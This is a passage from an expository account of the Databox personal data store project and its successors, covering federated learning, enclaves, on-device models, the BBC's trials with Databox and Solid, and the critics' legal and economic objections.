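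A hierarchy of aggregators can calculate a weighted average in stages. An aggregator for the first two homes would get (100 × 2 + 300 × 3) / 400 = 2.75, and pass on that value with the number of examples, 400. A higher aggregator would then calculate (400 × 2.75 + 600 × 4) / 1,000, which is again 3.5. The higher aggregator never receives the first two homes' separate updates, but the lower one does unless the homes mask them.

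He also called distributed differential privacy "tricky", probably because it is hard to add the right amount of noise without a trusted aggregator. A trusted aggregator can add noise once, to the total. If the households trust nobody, each must add that much noise to its own contribution, and the noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of households. For 10,000 households, it is 100 times as large. Each household could instead add a small share of the noise and mask its contribution, but then everyone's privacy depends on enough of the others adding their shares.

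The first part of the slides covers a different solution, the secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. An organisation could use enclaves to analyse sensitive records on rented cloud computers without trusting the cloud company with them. Crowcroft wrote that the Databox and the HAT "take opposite view", because they decentralise the data again. He suggested combining the two approaches by keeping a copy of a personal data store in a cloud enclave in case the owner's device failed or was stolen. He warned of many "side channel" problems, in which an attacker learns secrets from clues such as timing or memory use.

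He presented the same two approaches in "Silver Linings", a talk in Edinburgh on 30 May 2019. According to the abstract on the University of Edinburgh's *ICSA/CDT in Data Science Seminar* page, both were ways to reduce "surveillance capitalism's worst excesses".

Google has since moved its own federated learning towards enclaves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the change for Gboard, the Android keyboard. Phones used to calculate updates themselves, but now they encrypt the training data and upload it to Google's servers, where enclaves do the training. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log of the programs that may read the data, and the key system will not unlock the data for any other program. Google's design resembles the 2011 dataware design, in which a catalogue signed the exact program that a person had approved,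 but adds hardware protection against the machine's operator.

Google reported that only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed during 38 days of training a Japanese model with the old system. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received it but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Google also reported that training an English model took three weeks, compared with two months for the previous model. The new model had a third of the previous model's privacy budget, which limits how much a model can reveal about any participant, and people typed just as fast with it.

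This is a serious challenge to the case for taking computation to the data, since it comes from the company that introduced federated learning. Some of the trouble was specific to phones, which can train only while they are charging and on Wi-Fi. A home hub is nearly always plugged in and connected. But the old system also required models small enough for the devices to train, and a cheap hub would have that problem too.

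The enclave approach gives up part of the Databox's purpose, because a copy of the data leaves the owner's device and the owner relies on the enclave and on keys that expire after a set time. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves have known security weaknesses. They had used the new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is small for 2026.

### What a home device can do in 2026

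The experiments of 2017 and 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, because personal devices can run much larger models. In June 2026 Apple introduced two language models that run on its devices. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion, but keeps most of them in the device's storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time to fit in working memory. Smaller models can run without special hardware. *Samsone* (2026) reports models that answer questions about sound on the main processor of a Samsung phone, producing 39 to 125 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.

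Phones can also adapt large models to their owners. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) used an iPhone 17 Pro to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly half a million times the size of the network that Haddadi's group trained on a Raspberry Pi. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on one person's past product reviews.

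Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, and with a history of 987 reviews a full charge ran out before training finished. The phone also heated up and slowed to about half its initial speed. A home hub on mains power would not have the battery problem, but memory would still be a constraint. The phone could not train a model with 8 billion parameters on histories of this kind because its operating system stopped the program when it used too much memory.

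The adapters worked as well as ones trained on a server. Geyko and colleagues tested this on shorter histories, typically of 36 records, which took about three minutes to train on. A household with modest amounts of data can therefore already adapt a fairly capable model locally on a high-end phone. They did not test any device as cheap as the computers that the Databox used.

Larger jobs still go to data centres. Apple sends requests that need complex reasoning or the use of other software to its most capable model, which runs in Google's cloud. Apple says the privacy guarantees there are the same as on its own servers. It also trained its models on cloud computers before putting any of them on a phone, using public, licensed and synthetic data but not its users' private data. Geyko and colleagues also depended on a server. They had to train the model on many people's reviews, so that it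 learned to predict ratings in general, before a phone could learn one person's tastes.

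## How the idea was received and what became of it (2015 to 2026)

In early February 2015, before anyone could try a Databox, the columnist John Naughton wrote about the proposal by Haddadi and colleagues in the Guardian, under the headline "Fightback against internet giants' stranglehold on personal data starts here". Naughton expected later generations to marvel that billions of people had accepted such a "grotesquely asymmetrical deal". He thought all attempts to change it rested on the belief that people's data belongs to them and that others should have access only on the owner's terms. He wrote that the search was on for technology that would make this possible and also be easy to use. ProjectVRM, an American project to give customers better tools for dealing with companies, reproduced part of the column.

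The Databox team never fully met the second condition, and Crowcroft later rejected the idea that data belongs to anyone.

### Interest from engineers and industry

The Royal Academy of Engineering chose the Databox as the first case study in its guidance on data sharing. It expected most of the value to come from combining kinds of data that different companies hold separately, so that people could, for instance, see how exercise affects their sleep. The Academy also reported that people are not very aware of risk, and may not know or care that devices in their homes share data with companies. The Databox team therefore had to explain both what an app would do with people's data and why they should care. The team planned user studies on how to present this information.

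Venture capital firms had shown interest in Databox, but the team had no fixed plans to sell anything. Nor was it explicitly looking at ways for people to make money from their data, although this had been the central subject of a 2016 paper by Perera and colleagues. The Academy suggested that householders or market research companies might pay for apps, or that the National Health Service might produce one for medical research. Horizon Digital Economy Research also worked with the firm Research Consulting on a report, *Market engagement in the Databox project*, to validate the idea of a Databox service and explore possible markets.

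Companies showed interest in Databox. In Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Mid Term Review Impact Highlights* (2019), Crabtree wrote that the team had demonstrated the approach to more than 5,000 of BT's largest customers and key decision-makers. DT42, an AI company, wanted to build the platform into BerryNet, its software for smart devices, and the researchers were exploring with Audi whether a Databox could work in a car. These were still plans in June 2019. The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, went further than any other partner.

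### What the BBC tried

The BBC's first experiments were exhibits. At the Mozilla Festival in 2016, its research department and the Databox team showed a kitchen in which household devices and media worked together. They then built the Living Room of the Future, which used data from connected devices to adapt what people watched while trying to protect their privacy. Visitors could see it in 2018 at the Foundation for Art and Creative Technologies and at the V&A museum's Digital Design Weekend.

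The BBC Box, which the broadcaster introduced in June 2019, was closer to a product. It consisted of a Raspberry Pi running the Databox software and a web app. Sharp, Ricklefs and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Media Through the Development of a Public Service Data Ecosystem* that the box collected a person's history from BBC iPlayer and Spotify, worked out a profile of their tastes, and released that profile to apps they had chosen. The team built one app, which used the profile to pick out BBC programmes and local events.

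Some press coverage made the device sound grander than it was. SlashGear's *BBC Box Personal Cloud Aims To Rewrite The Rules On Internet Privacy* compared the box with Google, which can combine a calendar with a map to help with a journey, and noted that the BBC's version would do this entirely locally. Sharp and colleagues at the BBC called it "a standalone technical demonstrator rather than a fully functioning system".

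For its next attempt the BBC switched to Solid, a set of proposed web standards started by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Solid keeps each person's data in a secure personal web server called a pod. The BBC gave each user a pod and an app called My PDS, which gathered their history from the BBC, Spotify and Netflix into a profile that they could inspect and edit. With the user's permission, a version of the BBC Sounds audio app used the profile to make recommendations. For example, it might recommend BBC interviews with the singer Jehnny Beth to someone who often played her music on Spotify. The BBC tested this in a closed trial at the start of 2021, remotely because of the pandemic. It also drew pictures of what apps for health, money and local life might look like.

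Sharp and colleagues describe three difficulties that any successor to the Databox would face.

Filling the store took a lot of work, because a user with accounts at ten companies had to go through ten separate procedures. Some companies offered a continuous connection and others a form for downloading a snapshot. The law required only that companies answer a written request within 30 days, and the files they sent back had little in common. A co-author of the 2015 proposal had run into the same problem, and the new data protection law had done little to solve it.

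The BBC also struggled to find a legal basis for the service. It would provide storage for data it could not see, some of it from other companies, and it was unsure what liability that created. Its lawyers settled on the "public task" provision, which covers work in the public interest and which the BBC had mostly used for collecting the television licence fee. That was enough for a trial but would not have covered a permanent service.

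The design did not require the BBC or Spotify to delete their own records, so the pod held an additional copy. Sharp and colleagues thought the obvious next step was to keep audience data only in the pods, but the BBC would then need federated learning or differential privacy to count a programme's viewers.

In 2022, the BBC was still running a pilot, and Computer Weekly's *Keeping personally identifiable data personal* described the Solid app as a proof of concept. Research Live's *A private life* (2023) reported on the broadcaster's research into public opinion of personal data stores. The BBC's published work progressed from exhibits to a demonstrator, then to a closed trial and a pilot, but none of these was a service open to the general public. The Databox influenced the later stages. Sharp and colleagues say they built on their experience with it, and Horizon Digital Economy Research's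 *The BBC’s new personalised data service* lists it among the earlier research, but the software people tried in 2021 was Solid.

### The critics

Scepticism about personal data stores is older than the Databox. In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues (2012) observed that developers had built many kinds of these systems but few people used them. They questioned whether the systems were desirable as well as whether they were feasible. Two papers from 2020, by Heleen Janssen, Jennifer Cobbe, Jatinder Singh and others at Crowcroft's university, discuss the Databox by name.

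Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020), in *Personal information management systems*, objected first to the burden on users. A householder can learn from a manifest what data an app wants, but to decide sensibly they also need to know what the developer could infer from the results and how someone might use those inferences to influence them. Janssen et al. doubted that better notices would solve this problem, because even knowledgeable people cannot evaluate what happens inside a company. They placed data stores in a tradition of "privacy self-management", in which individuals have to protect their own privacy and take the blame when they fail.

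The Databox's previews and risk ratings reduce the work of judging an app but leave the decision to the householder. Janssen and her co-authors mention a more promising remedy, in which a civil society group or another trusted body writes a set of preferences that people can adopt whole. This would fit the 2014 paper on Human-Data Interaction, which never assumed that everybody would exercise their agency all the time. Householders would have to decide whose preferences to trust, but that is easier than judging each app themselves.

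Incentives are a problem for both the companies that would use the data and whoever runs the app store. Companies are supposed to gain access to more kinds of data without the cost and legal risk of storing it. That might well attract an energy supplier that knows nothing about its customers beyond their meter readings, but it offers much less to a large platform that already has the data. Janssen and colleagues found many possible sources of income for app store operators, including subscriptions, transaction fees and renting out the boxes, but no settled business model. An operator that depends on fees from developers loses money whenever it bans one. It may not catch the dishonest ones either, because operators generally promise not to look inside people's boxes, and letting inspectors in would also create an opening for attackers.

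*Why Databox?*, a short statement of the project's case, raises the question of whether the law should forbid companies to take people's data when the same processing could happen in private. A ban would solve the incentive problem, but it would make the Databox depend on legislation, which the 2015 proposal had considered too slow.

*Decentralized data processing*, the second paper, by Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues, deals with legal responsibility. European data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. With a Databox, the developer writes the program, the householder installs it and sets its limits, and the platform's operator decides what any program can do. All three have some influence, and legal responsibility depends on actual influence, regardless of the contract. Janssen and her co-authors concluded that the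 division of responsibility was unclear. The Databox project had not been studying liability in detail, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, although someone would have to settle the legal grounds before the system went into use.

The critics also questioned one of the design's apparent virtues, its insistence on consent. The team may have had little choice, because separate European rules on privacy in electronic communications generally require consent before a developer can process data on a physical device in someone's home. But consent does not suit every purpose. A company may sometimes check for fraud without asking its customers, for example, and it was unclear how a data store could accommodate that.

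In Sifted's *the quest to reclaim our data*, Janssen raised her simplest objection, that people lose control of their data once they share it from a personal data store. The Databox team agreed that this was true of any data that left the box, so they tried to send out very little. Her objection applies more strongly to stores that release raw data.

Sending out less data does not answer the criticism about collective power, though. Suppose 10,000 households let an insurer's app compare their habits with their past claims, and the boxes mask their answers so that the insurer sees only totals. Each household learns something about itself, but the insurer learns which habits go with expensive claims and can use this to set prices for everyone, including people who refused to install the app. Secure aggregation and added noise protect individuals but don't prevent this, because the insurer needs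 only the totals. Janssen and colleagues argued that data stores which encourage this kind of analysis could widen the gap between companies and the public.

The Databox papers have no real answer to this. They describe analysis across many homes as one of the system's benefits, and Crowcroft had said that he did not object to large-scale analysis as such. A householder can withhold their own data, but one refusal in 10,000 changes almost nothing. Correcting the imbalance would take some form of joint bargaining, or rules about how insurers may use what they learn.

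### Crowcroft looks back

In *Redhouse Gases*, Crowcroft, Tyson and Mortier (2020) addressed the same imbalance with a manifesto for "re-decentralization", dated two days before Janssen, Cobbe and Singh published their criticism. They argued that concentrated data leads to concentrated wealth because the data's owners can collect rent without making anything new, and they wanted a "modest push-back". They described the chapter as very personal views and potentially revisionist history, and invited people who remembered events differently to disagree.

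The manifesto presents the Databox as an initial success that "led to the BBC adopting the Databox" as an open platform, on which outside parties could, for example, obtain viewing statistics without learning what any individual had watched. "Adopting" is too strong a word. The BBC's researchers described a demonstrator that was not a fully functioning system, and within weeks of the manifesto they were testing the demonstrator's replacement on Solid.

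The chapter is more convincing on the obstacles. Home broadband usually uploads much more slowly than it downloads, because its designers expected people to watch videos, not serve them. Home connections also fail, sometimes for hours. Crowcroft and colleagues recommended keeping several copies of the data in different places, as cloud companies do. One of the Databox's proposers had gathered 55 GB of personal records. At 10 megabits a second, uploading one copy of them would take about 12 hours, and uploading six would take three days. That is slow but bearable, since it happens once. If each home is offline 1% of the time, a person with a single copy loses access for more than three days a year. With two copies in homes whose connections fail independently, that drops to under an hour. Connections that share a street cabinet would not fail independently, so the copies need to be some distance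 apart.

By this time the authors had stopped worrying much about the firewalls and similar equipment that, in 2015, had seemed to push every home device back towards the cloud. They mentioned address translation, which makes it harder to connect to a home from outside, only in a footnote, as a "minor annoyance" that Skype and others had learned to work around.

They found the social obstacles harder. People who share storage or bandwidth need a reason not to take more than they give. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, rewards users who upload, while Guifi, a community network, charges its members and runs as a collective. Mastodon, a decentralised social network, relies on volunteers. Developers who want to grow quickly have an incentive to rent space in the cloud instead. The authors took comfort from the fact that the internet had stayed small compared with the telephone network for its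 first 20 years. They also worried about integrity. Rivals had sabotaged early file-sharing networks by offering worthless files under the right names, and it is difficult to check for this without a central authority. Fake accounts cause similar problems.

Crowcroft and colleagues viewed property differently from the way Naughton had described it. If you give someone a copy of your data, you still have yours, and the copy costs almost nothing to make. Data is also not much like a book or an invention, since creating it may have taken no effort, and it may even be a waste product. They concluded that what matters is control over use. Their example was rented shoes that send their wearer advertisements and remarks about how they walk, because renting, unlike buying, lets the company keep following the customer after they leave the shop.

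This weakens the common argument that companies are taking something that belongs to their users, but it does not rule out the market that Crowcroft and Perera's group proposed in 2016, because people can charge for access to something they do not own. The chapter's closing list includes the line "She who can access my data, owes me".

The authors also conceded that a different business model might go a long way towards removing the need for storage at the edge, which is central to the Databox. If people paid a company to look after their data, and the company sold no advertising, it would have little temptation to pry. On that view, the box in the home is partly a defence against the way cloud companies make money.

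### After the grant

The last release that Horizon lists is version 0.5.0, from August 2018, and the funding ended in May 2020. In August 2020, Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues classed the Databox among systems at an early stage of development and not readily available to consumers. Some of the work continued in Defence Against Dark Artefacts, another EPSRC project, which Horizon Digital Economy Research described as an extension of the Databox from privacy to security. Its researchers set out to learn how household devices normally behave on a network, so that software could detect abnormal behaviour. They planned a public, Wikipedia-style collection of device profiles, updated with information from the Databox platform. They also saw that revealing what devices do can expose family members' activities to one another, such as a teenager playing online games at two in the morning.

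The Hub-of-All-Things led to a spin-off company, first called HAT Data Exchange and then Dataswift, which raised venture capital and spent 2015 to 2018 building technical services and a legal framework around the project's open-source accounts. Crowcroft and his co-authors wrote that Dataswift's platform "shares some creative ancestry" with the Databox. By 2020 people could use Dataswift's platform or rivals such as Mydex and Digi.me. HAT stored its users' data in the cloud, and Janssen, Cobbe and Singh found that cloud-hosted stores were by far the most common kind. Most of the first designs to reach the public were therefore cloud-hosted, an approach the 2015 proposal had argued against.

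Solid attracted the most institutional support. In 2020 its website still warned that pods were for highly technical developers, but the government of Flanders then began a project to give every citizen one, according to the Digital Futures Commission's *Data from cradle to grave*. A government can fill an empty store with its own records, which no start-up can do.

Personal data stores had still not become popular by the end of 2023. *Improving Data Minimization through Decentralized Data Architectures* (2023) calls Solid the best-known attempt at one and describes adoption of the concept as "lackluster". The paper suggests that one missing piece was a way for companies to query many stores at once. It proposes privacy-controlled summaries that are kept outside the central server, update as people's data changes, and send the server only combined results. Crowcroft, Haddadi and Mortier had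 suggested something very similar in *Privacy Analytics* eleven years earlier.
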